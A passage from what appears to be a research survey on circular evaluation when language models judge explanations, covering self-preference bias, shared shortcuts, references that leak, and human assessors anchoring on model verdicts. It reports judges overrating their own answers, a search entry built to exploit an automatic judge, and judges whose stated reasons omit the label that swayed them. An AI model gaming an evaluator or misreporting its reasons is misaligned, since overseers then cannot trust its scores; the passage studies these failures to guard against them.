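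A judge's score is the explanation's quality plus an error. The evaluation is circular when a connection between the judge and what it judges pushes that error upwards, so the explanation scores higher than it would with an equally accurate judge that lacked the connection. Circularity can also inflate results about the judge, such as its measured agreement with experts.

One way to detect circularity is to keep the items the same and change the judge. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results by predicted relevance. Each re-ranker judged the results of all eight. The 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA ranked its own results first and those of the 13-billion-parameter version second, and the 13-billion-parameter version did the reverse. Both judged the same results, so quality can't explain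 the reversal.

Circularity is not always clearly distinct from ordinary bias. The training that makes a model write long answers may also make it rate them higher as a judge. Its own explanations then benefit from what looks like an ordinary bias, although long explanations from other sources benefit too.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, describe circularity as a feedback loop between an evaluator's assumptions and a system's design. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that a language model's verdict on a language model's output is always circular, however good the judge. This is too strong, because independent evidence can justify trusting any kind of judge. In Arunkumar V's study, for example, a program with exact rules confirmed that GPT-6 Luna was nearly always right about which advice would reverse a refusal.

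Circularity can arise in four ways, each with its own premises.

### The judge's own model wrote the explanation

Self-preference inflates an explainer's score if the judge rewards text that resembles its own model's writing, the resemblance is not a sign of quality, and competing explanations resemble that writing less. Dietz and colleagues suggest that judges reward this resemblance because a language model tends to give higher scores to text it would have been likely to generate. GPT-4o's security descriptions may have had this advantage when GPT-4o graded them.

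A judge that prefers its own model's explanations may rank them highly because they are better. Ansari and colleagues therefore hold the answer fixed and compare the rank it gets from its own model with its average rank from other models. If a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank the same answer 3.5 on average, the difference of 1.5 places can't come from a difference in the answer. The other judges could still have underrated it, and only an independent standard could settle that.

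A judge's preference for its own model's answers does not affect a comparison if all the competitors use that model. *User as Code* (2026) compares seven memory systems for personalised AI agents. Gemini 3 Flash wrote and judged the answers for all seven, and Claude Opus 4.7 then judged the same 7,700 answers. On one of the two datasets, Claude scored every system 2 to 6 percentage points lower than Gemini had. On the other, the two judges agreed almost completely, with kappas of 0.89 to 0.97. The paper concludes that the shared model family did not materially distort the comparison. But self-preference would have raised all seven systems' scores, so the result does not show that Gemini would judge fairly between its own answers and Claude's.

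Self-preference may also be absent. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated how relevant the original and rewritten documents were to the query. The rewritten documents did not get higher ratings, and slightly more of them than of the originals got low ratings. Relevance depends mainly on what a document is about, which rewriting leaves unchanged. A judge's preference for certain writing styles probably affects ratings of an explanation's clarity or coherence more than ratings of relevance.

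### The judge and the explained model learned the same shortcut

Models trained on similar data can learn the same misleading pattern. This makes an evaluation circular if the explained model relies on the pattern and the judge treats it as a good reason.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to read X-ray reports and flag pneumonia. Staff use a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds, and these patients have pneumonia more often, so the classifier learns to rely on the word "portable". A faithful explainer ranks "portable" first, while an unfaithful one ranks "opacity" first, a term for a shadow on the lung that can be a sign of pneumonia.

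| Reader | Faithful explanation ("portable") | Unfaithful explanation ("opacity") |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Alarmed, and investigates the classifier | Finds it sensible |
| Judge that shares the shortcut | Approves | Approves |
| Judge that does not share it | Marks it down as odd | Approves |

If the judge has also learned to associate "portable" with pneumonia, it gives a high score to an explanation that should have caused alarm. The hospital may then keep using a classifier that misses pneumonia in patients who can walk to the X-ray department. If the judge does not share the shortcut, it scores the faithful explanation lower than one that hides the fault. A radiologist would also find "portable" odd, but she could conclude that the classifier was to blame. A researcher who has only the judge's low score can't tell whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault.

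The two judges err in opposite directions. Only the one that shares the shortcut makes a circular error; the other mistakes plausibility for faithfulness. The circular error does most harm when the hospital is checking whether its classifier is safe, and the other error does most harm when a researcher is choosing between explainers. A judge that shares only some of a classifier's shortcuts will make both errors, which can cancel out in its average score.

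It is uncertain how often language models share shortcuts with the systems they judge. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) warned that many language models learn from very similar web pages and may therefore give highly correlated judgements. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) argues that, because of this kind of dependence, agreement between a judge and a related model does not automatically count as independent verification.

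The re-rankers in Meng and colleagues' study provide weak evidence of such sharing. RankLLaMA and monoT5 are built on different language models but trained on the same search data, and each tended to rate the other's family second only to its own. But both gave low ratings to a third family, Rank1, trained on the same data. Unlike the other two, Rank1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a similar method may matter more than similar data. Human assessors also scored Rank1 below the other two, although they had not judged many of the documents it found.

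### Developers tune explainers to a model-written reference

A language model's reference answers will differ from an expert's in some consistent ways. If developers train or select explainers to match the model's answers and then evaluate them against the same answers, reproducing those differences can raise the explainers' scores.

Lu and Ma suggest that developers could optimise explainers for faithfulness and plausibility together. If GPT-4's word rankings defined plausibility, an explainer could raise its rank correlation with GPT-4 by leaving unimportant words in sentence order, as GPT-4 appears to do. This would not help readers understand the classifier any better.

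Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have debated this problem at length. They traditionally pay people to label documents as relevant or irrelevant to a query, then score each search system by how highly it ranks the relevant ones. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, points out that a language model labelling documents does the same job as a search system, since both predict relevance. A proxy judge can likewise produce explanations itself, as GPT-4 did when Lu and Ma tested its word rankings for faithfulness. If they had also scored GPT-4 for plausibility, it would have matched its own reference perfectly.

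Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) argued for automatic labels in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. In their TREC 2024 study, described earlier, the GPT-4o-based tool UMBRELA ranked search systems much as human assessors did.

Clarke and Dietz replied partly with a demonstration. A team at TREC had collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the resulting order. The team designed this entry to exploit automatic judging, and it ranked 5th according to UMBRELA but 28th according to people. The team had not used UMBRELA's prompt, so ordering documents with a similar judge was enough to get a high rank from UMBRELA.

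Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results before UMBRELA scored them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality with UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Kendall's tau between the human and automatic orderings of the top 60 systems fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

The near-perfect scores are clearer evidence of inflation than the fall in tau. Among the top 20 systems, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement there existed before the simulation. Reordering every system's results with the same labels also makes the systems more alike and so harder to rank. The simulation is an extreme case, however, because it used exactly the same labels twice.

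Human assessors also found that the reordering improved the results. Tuning an explainer to GPT-4's rankings could likewise produce a real improvement, but the circular score would exaggerate it.

A reference can also hide improvements. Soboroff argues that no system can measurably outperform the reference, because every departure from it counts as a mistake, even a correct one. In an experiment from 2001, he labelled randomly chosen search results as relevant and scored systems against them. The best systems scored as badly as the worst, because random choice favoured documents that many systems had found, while the best systems also found relevant documents that the others had missed. An explainer that found a real influence GPT-4 had overlooked would lose marks in the same way.

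Human-written references are a safeguard only if a model can't guess them. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a competition in which assessors had written, without a language model's help, questions and answers that a good report should cover. A system that generated its own list of likely questions sometimes guessed an assessor's question, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular claimant. The researchers also gave the system the assessors' complete list, to simulate perfect guessing. They conclude that systems can reach near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation leak or are predictable. Expert word rankings for short film reviews are probably partly predictable, since nearly anyone would put "enjoy" near the top.

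### People saw the model's answer before giving their own

Researchers validate a proxy judge by comparing it with human labels. The comparison is circular if the people labelling saw a model's output first and moved their answers towards it, but the researchers treated those answers as independent. This makes the judge look more accurate than it is, which lends false support to every study that uses it.

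Suppose an expert working alone would agree with the judge on 80 of 100 explanations, and each accepts half of them. Cohen's kappa is then 0.60. If she sees the judge's verdicts first and adopts them in half of the 20 cases where she would have disagreed, agreement rises to 90 and kappa to about 0.80, even though the judge has not improved.

Dietz and colleagues use the term "rubber-stamp effect" for assessors' tendency to go along with a model's answer, and cite experiments in which assessors did so even when the answer was demonstrably wrong. Tiredness and repetition can make the effect worse. The film-review rationales in Mihaila's study may be affected if people produced them by checking a language model's drafts.

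It can be hard to tell from finished labels whether a model's grades influenced the human assessors. In one part of their study, Upadhyay and colleagues showed assessors the relevance grade UMBRELA had given each passage. On average, these assessors labelled 50 passages per query highly relevant and 19 perfectly relevant, almost the same as UMBRELA's 51 and 20. Other assessors, who worked on different queries and did not see the grades, also came close to UMBRELA's totals, with 54 and 15 compared with its 51 and 17, so the match in the first group does not establish that those assessors copied the grades. In both groups, UMBRELA had already filtered out the passages it graded irrelevant. Having people label the same passages with and without the model's grades would show how far the grades influenced them.

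### Why a good correlation does not rule circularity out

Suppose a proxy judge scores equal numbers of explanations from two equally good explainers, one of which uses the judge's own model. The quality of the explanations has a standard deviation of 1, and an expert measures it exactly. The judge's score is the quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, plus a bonus b if its own model wrote the text. The bonus adds b²/4 to the variance of the pooled scores, so the correlation between judge and expert is

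r = 1 / √(1 + 0.7² + b²/4)

The correlation r is 0.82 when the judge gives no bonus to its own model's explanations, and 0.80 when it gives a bonus of 0.5. But with that bonus, the judge scores its own model half a standard deviation of quality above an equally good explainer.

| Bonus for the judge's own model | Correlation with the expert | Random pairs in which the judge prefers its own model's text |
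|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 61% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 72% |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 81% |

The correlation barely changes because most of the variation in scores still comes from real differences in quality. Even a judge that adds a bonus of 1.5 has a correlation that many papers would report as strong. If the rival explainer were actually better by 0.3, a bonus of 0.5 for the favoured explainer would put the rival 0.2 behind.

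The bias is much easier to see in the average difference between the judge's scores and the expert's, calculated for each explainer, than in the correlation. With 50 explanations from each explainer, a gap of 0.5 between the two average differences would be more than three times its standard error. Calculating the correlation separately for each explainer would not reveal the bias, because adding the same bonus to every score in a group leaves the correlation within that group at 0.82. A larger validation study would not help much either, since it would take about 1,600 explanations to distinguish a correlation of 0.80 from 0.82, and a researcher would not know to expect 0.82.

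The same thing happened with the re-rankers that Meng and colleagues tested. On the 2019 search data, the two RankLLaMA judges each ranked their own results first, even though both ordered the 37 competing systems much as human assessors did, each with a tau of 0.89 on one standard measure.

### Using a different model as the judge

Using GPT-4 to evaluate explanations of a BERT classifier can still be circular, even though GPT-4 is a different and much larger model. If the explanations are Shapley values, which are calculated with a formula, GPT-4 can't be showing a preference for its own writing. But GPT-4 and the classifier may rely on the same shortcut, the explainers may have been tuned to GPT-4's answers, or the human labels may have been influenced by a model.

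Some evidence suggests that changing the model family helps. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which generates questions for evaluating reports, tested its method against a system designed to exploit this kind of evaluation. A judge from a different family and questions grounded in source documents together protected the method from circularity, so the result does not show how much the change of family contributed.

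Other evidence suggests that language model judges can favour systems built on other language models. Balog and colleagues compared rankings by language models, most of them from the older T5 family, with an ideal ranking based on human relevance labels. On the 2019 data, the ideal ranking scored 0.89 with human labels and the language models scored 0.67 to 0.75. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the ideal ranking scored 0.86 and the language models scored 0.88 to 0.95, so the order reversed. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the same human labels were used to produce the ideal ranking and to score it. Any other judge, including a second group of people, would probably have given that ranking a lower score.

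Different LLM judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that judges often disagreed with human votes on the same items, and that a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), language models that scored graduate students' English writing agreed with one another more than with people in nearly every comparison. The models may share a bias or may interpret the scoring criteria more consistently than people do, but either way their agreement is not independent confirmation.

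Faggioli and colleagues consider two further defences. The first is that the judge may be too expensive for developers to build into their own systems. This fails once developers can afford to run it on a few items, as they easily could with explanations. The second is that the judge may have information the judged system lacks. Faggioli and colleagues reply that if people must supply this information, people are still needed, and if a machine can collect it, the judged system could obtain it too.

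The reply works less well for explanations. If the judge's extra information comes from experiments on the model being explained, an explainer that obtains the same information and uses it correctly will give more faithful explanations, which is what researchers want the competition to reward. Soboroff also makes an exception for judges with privileged information, such as a model trained on human labels for the test queries.

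### Biases that human experts share

Evaluation by human experts can be circular too. If radiologists labelled the classifier's training reports and had come to treat "portable" as a sign of pneumonia, their colleagues might approve the same bad explanation. Soboroff accepts that a human answer key also limits measurement, because researchers can't use it to detect a system that does better than the person who wrote it. Faggioli and colleagues note that disagreements between people usually don't affect which search system scores best unless the disagreements are systematic, and the same condition applies to a proxy judge.

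How much this objection matters depends on what researchers want to measure. Clarke and Dietz argue that only people can supply the standard for a search system, because its purpose is to be useful to people. The same argument applies to whether an explanation is clear, convincing or useful to a doctor. If most doctors find a certain style confusing, explanations in that style will be less useful to them, even if a language model rates the style as clear. The argument does not apply to faithfulness, because the standard there is what the explained model does.

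Using experts also reduces the risk of circularity for practical reasons. Developers can't consult a radiologist thousands of times while they tune an explainer, so they have less opportunity to learn her quirks. A hospital can also recruit experts with different training, whereas repeated answers from one model all come from the same source. These advantages disappear if all the experts trained together or saw the model's answer before giving their own.

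## Experiments on self-preference and shared errors between models

A judge may give its own model's text a high score because it is biased or because the text is better. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, answered the same requests, and each then judged the pairs of answers. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3 per cent of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0 per cent of the time. Three other models, acting as referees, preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 per cent of the time, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's judgements alone would suggest that it favoured them.

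Researchers have tried several ways to separate bias from quality, and their estimates of self-preference differ widely.

### Separating self-preference from quality

Chen and colleagues subtract a *gold judgement*, an independent estimate of how good the answers are, made by three referee models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is the share of comparisons a model's answers win when the model itself judges, minus the share they win when the referees judge. It is −2.2 percentage points for Qwen in the example above. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, the referees gave the larger model 66 per cent of the wins and human annotators gave it 63 per cent. The referees and annotators chose the same winner in only 74 pairs (Cohen's kappa of about 0.43), so the referees are better at estimating overall win rates than at judging individual pairs.

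The DBG score also makes incompetent judges look biased. A judge that chooses at random gives its own answers half the wins. If the referees give those answers 10 per cent of the wins, the DBG score is 40 points without any favouritism. Chen and colleagues report 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version, and conclude that larger models are less biased. Much of that difference could arise because larger models are better at judging.

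Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a competitor's, and measured how likely the judge was to prefer it anyway. They then replaced it with another model's answer that was also wrong or worse, and measured again. Only the excess for the judge's own answer counts as self-preference:

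excess = P(judge prefers its own inferior answer) − P(judge prefers another model's inferior answer)

When GPT-4 compared news summaries, it gave its own inferior summaries a 47 per cent chance of being better and other models' inferior summaries about 70 per cent. Without the second figure, the first would look like strong self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, correcting for judges' tendency to favour other models' inferior answers too left only 10.4 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported, and about half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

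This is the strongest evidence that researchers have exaggerated self-preference, but the results behind the average differ widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 judges showed a significant preference. The excess was 19 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models tended to show more bias. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, as one would expect if the DBG score penalises weak judges.

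The correction also doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate, because a judge can prefer other models' wrong answers as much as its own.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of nearly equal quality, as measured by their average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured how often each of 20 judges chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. The results ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

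Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each of the two outside answers takes a turn as the target, so the baseline averages at most 50 per cent whatever style the judge prefers. A judge that writes bulleted lists and prefers them in any answer would still appear to favour itself. The subtraction mainly corrects for judges that change their verdict when the order of the answers changes.

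They also tested a remedy on four of the most biased judges. Each judge chose the better answer instead of scoring the answers, and did so separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This reduced the measured bias by 31.5 per cent on average and by 70 per cent for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

Strict criteria do not eliminate self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges yes-or-no questions that a program could check, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to pass its own failing code than failing code from unrelated models. Its errors were rare, however, as 97 per cent of all its verdicts were correct. It may also have missed the same mistake when judging the code that it had made when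 writing it. On a test of following simple instructions, only two of 12 judges significantly favoured themselves.

Self-preference still shifted scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, where judges check medical conversations against criteria written by people. GPT-5 overrated itself by about four points compared with a panel of models. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models.

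### Eight judges of medical answers

Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed only the judge. Their 13,760 judgements cover eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and every model served as both author and judge.

In the first setting, the models answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical information service. The questions covered 30 specialties, and each model answered as the relevant specialist. Each judge received all eight answers in random order, without the models' names. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst. This produced 4,960 judgements.

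In the second setting, the models played doctors in 200 scenarios from clinical teaching cases, and another model, Mistral Small, played the patient. The judges assessed each consultation after two, four, six and eight turns, which added 6,400 judgements. Two further checks on the specialist questions produced the remaining 2,400.

The main measure, *Answer Rank Bias*, is how many places higher an answer's own model ranks it than the other seven judges do on average, where rank 1 is best:

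D = (1/7) Σ r(other judges) − r(own judge)

*Answer Score Bias* is the score a model gives its own answer minus the average score the other judges give that answer. *Own-Answer Win Rate* is the share of competing answers that a judge ranks below its own.

| Judge | Rank bias, questions | Score bias, questions | Win rate, questions | Rank bias, consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | +0.89 |
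| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | +0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | +0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% | +0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% | +0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% | +0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% | +0.22 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average (95 per cent interval 1.18 to 1.26). GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7 (calculated from the published averages).

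The three measures can give conflicting results for the same judge. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above nearly all competitors, so it must have scored the competitors harshly too. Qwen3.8-27B rarely preferred its own answers, but the other judges rated them even lower. Opus preferred its own answers almost every time, but the other judges also ranked them about second on average. This meant Opus's rank bias could hardly have exceeded 1, so its value of 0.97 does not show that it was less biased than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

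The average self-preference bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places at every consultation length, with no significant trend. Qwen3.5-122B went from the best-ranked doctor after two turns to the worst after eight, but as a judge it still ranked itself higher than the other judges did.

Removing the five criteria barely changed the average bias, which was 1.26 places on 100 questions judged only for overall quality. Only Qwen3.8-27B no longer showed a clear preference for its own answers. Naming the author of every answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 questions. The judges therefore favoured their own answers even without names, so hiding the names is not an adequate safeguard.

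These results show that the ranking depends on the judge, but not that the judge is wrong about its own answers. Suppose citing clinical guidelines is an essential criterion for a model. It will cite them in its own answers and rank answers that cite them highly, and experienced doctors might rank those answers highly too. The planned review by doctors was incomplete when Ansari and colleagues published, so it is unclear how much of the 1.22 places is error.

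This may also explain why Roytburg and colleagues found so little self-preference, while Ansari and colleagues found it in every judge. Many of the questions Roytburg and colleagues used had a correct answer, whereas doctors' questions leave more room for disagreement about what makes a good answer. The two studies also used different models and defined bias differently.

### Preference for related models

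Ansari and colleagues' figures suggest that using another model from the same company as the judge would do little to avoid self-preference. On average, judges from an answer's own family ranked it 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. But that average includes rankings by the model that wrote the answer, and Ansari and colleagues say they cannot separate self-preference from preference for the same family.

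Their two averages still allow an estimate. Let s be how many places higher a model ranks its own answers than judges from other families do, and t how many places higher the other model in its family ranks them. The family figure is the average of the two, so (s + t)/2 = 1.27. The main measure compares a model with seven other judges, one of which is from its own family, so s − t/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives s ≈ 1.39 and t ≈ 1.16. If both published averages weight the answers equally, the other model in the family favoured a model's answers almost as much as the model itself did.

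*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference in four older open families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, with no judge evaluating its own text. It compared the support each family's answers got from their own family's judge and from the other judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0 per cent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent from the others, while Yi's got 49.7 and 42.1 per cent, so both families had an advantage of 7.6 percentage points with their own judge. Gemma's advantage was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mixes preference with answer quality. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, so on that measure Qwen has a bias of 16.0 points and Yi has almost none.

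The average of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a public ranking. A preference of this size would matter little when one explainer is far better than another, but it could easily determine which of two good ones scores higher.

Familiar wording may account for part of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, and found that the average word or word fragment was about twice as probable in answers from the judge's own family. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. This correlation does not show that familiar wording causes the preference, since answers from the same family may also be similar in structure and in what they include.

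When they removed every comparison in which a judge's own family took part, their estimates of the four families' strengths stayed the same to four decimal places. Each family had one judge on the panel, so the judges' preferences for their own families could largely cancel out, although such exact agreement is surprising when the preferences were unequal. In a study with a single judge, they cannot cancel out. Changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5 per cent of the pairwise outcomes.

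Models that accept images show similar preferences. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 such models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions, which produced 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions, whether or not the judge also had captions written by people. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture and gave its own caption full marks, while most other judges scored that caption below their average.

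Koyama and colleagues express the bias in standard deviations, so their figures measure how unusual a judge's score for itself is, not how many points the bias adds. InternVL2.5 reached 3.0, close to the maximum of about 3.3 possible with 12 judges. GPT-4o's bias was among the smallest, at 0.55 with human captions and 1.08 without.

Models can also become related through training data. *Preference leakage* is the bias that can arise when a judge, or a closely related model, supplied training data for the model being evaluated. Koyama and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, one of which was trained partly on LLaVA-1.5's training data. This fits preference leakage, but the later models also inherited parts of LLaVA-1.5's design, so the data may not be the only cause.

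Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced each one's preference for itself over the other. This may be only because the two had come to write alike, in which case each might still favour the other over a third model trained on different data. Similarly, if a researcher trains an explainer on reasons written by GPT-4 and then uses GPT-4 as the judge, it might favour the explainer because they write alike.

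### Stated authorship and other irrelevant cues

Judges also respond to claims about who wrote a text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. When no label said which model had made a selection, most judges scored their own higher. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81 per cent of the time.

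They then told the judges that a selection was either "your own" or another language model's, and varied the label independently of the true author. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the true author made no significant difference. Some judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own, some lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's, and most did both. In a repeat with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

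This seems to conflict with the medical study, where naming the model that wrote each text slightly reduced the bias. However, Ansari and colleagues used names such as "GPT-5.6 Sol", which a judge may not recognise as its own, whereas the words "your own" are explicit. This matters for self-explanations because a researcher who asks a model to explain its answer and then grade the explanation in the same conversation is in effect attaching the "your own" label.

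Labels giving an answer's source or date also affect which answer a model chooses. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this on 100 pairs of human answers from ELI5, a collection of questions asking for simple explanations. When the first answer was labelled "expert" and the second was labelled as having an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first 62 per cent of the time. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answer 44 per cent of the time. Date labels had a larger effect: GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and 42 per cent of the time when the dates were swapped. The effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash was about half as large.

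The judges had to give a reason for each verdict, and they cited clarity or completeness but never a label. A proxy judge's written justification is therefore poor evidence that the judge ignored irrelevant information, such as the name of a well-known explanation method in the prompt.

### How often models make the same mistake

Shared error can mislead an evaluation even when the judge has no preference for any model's writing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes *joint failure*, the chance that two models are both wrong when at least one of them is, from *error agreement*, the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

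Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about four questions and at least one would be wrong on about 36, so joint failure would be 4 out of 36, or 11 per cent. If both are wrong on 12 questions, at least one is wrong on 28, so joint failure is 12 out of 28, or 43 per cent. If they choose the same wrong option on nine of those 12, error agreement is 75 per cent.

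*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Some of the agreement on wrong answers probably comes from the questions, because good multiple-choice tests include a tempting wrong option. People who got these questions wrong might often choose it too.

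*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that it gives as typical for people. This probably exaggerates the difference between models and people. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who always answer 50 per cent make perfectly correlated errors, even if they have nothing else in common. A fair comparison would need people's forecasts on the same questions.

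Smaller and more careful tests found weaker evidence of shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, but with only 12 such answers, the excess over chance was not statistically significant. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall ability, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. Multiple-choice studies can therefore mistake a habit of choosing "A" for a shared misconception.

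Researchers will want to use the strongest models as judges, so it matters whether shared errors increase with capability. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reported that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable, and that judges favour models that resemble them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found highly correlated errors among larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

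Part of this trend could arise without models becoming more alike in how they work. Better models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their errors is on questions that are ambiguous, have a tempting wrong option or have a wrong answer key. When the key is wrong, two excellent models would both give the correct answer, and this would be counted as a shared error.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a formal argument that a judge accepts another model's mistakes more readily when they resemble its own. The more plausible a model finds a wrong answer, the more likely it is to adopt that answer from another source. Suppose two sources are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a judge accepts 60 per cent of the errors it would have made itself but only 10 per cent of other errors. If the first source makes only errors the judge would have made and the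 second makes only other errors, the judge accepts a wrong answer from them in 6 per cent and 1 per cent of cases respectively. The judge would therefore rate the first source more highly, although the two are equally accurate.

### Whether the results apply to explanations

None of these experiments had judges evaluate explanations of an AI system's output. They used medical answers, computer code, captions, story elements and test questions. The closest material is the ELI5 answers and the answers to the 16 requests for an explanation among Yang and colleagues' 100 prompts, but these explain a topic rather than a model's output. Seven of the 20 judges in that study significantly favoured their own answers to the 16 requests, by about 25 percentage points on average, although the paper's tables give inconsistent figures for individual judges.

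Self-preference should also affect evaluations of explanations if language models wrote the competing explanations, some of those explanations resemble the judge's own writing more than others, and the scoring is partly subjective. Comparisons of free-text reasons from several models, scored for clarity or coherence, usually meet all three conditions. Gao and colleagues' security study, in which GPT-4o graded descriptions that it had partly written, is a likely case. A list of Shapley values doesn't meet the first condition, but the risk returns if researchers use a language model to put the values into sentences.

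Shared errors, by contrast, matter only if the judge's opinion of the output affects its grade for the explanation. This seems likely for self-explanations, which argue for the model's own answer. If the explained model misdiagnoses a patient and the judge would have made the same diagnosis, the judge will probably find the reasons convincing. Roytburg and colleagues' control would rightly not count this as self-preference, because the judge would be just as convinced by another model's argument for the same diagnosis, but a hospital that relied on the judge would still miss the mistake.

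How much self-preference and shared errors affect ratings of explanations is unknown. Both effects would be easiest to measure on systems with known rules, such as those Arunkumar V used, because a program could check whether a judge had overrated its own model's explanations or the other judges had underrated them.

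## Study designs that keep some expert judgement

Researchers can often pay experts to rate a hundred explanations when rating all of them would be too expensive. They can use those ratings to decide whether a proxy judge may replace an expert, to correct the judge's average score, or to check the explanations it ranks highest.

### Comparing the judge with each expert in turn

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, devised a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 items, and has five steps:

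1. Set one expert aside.
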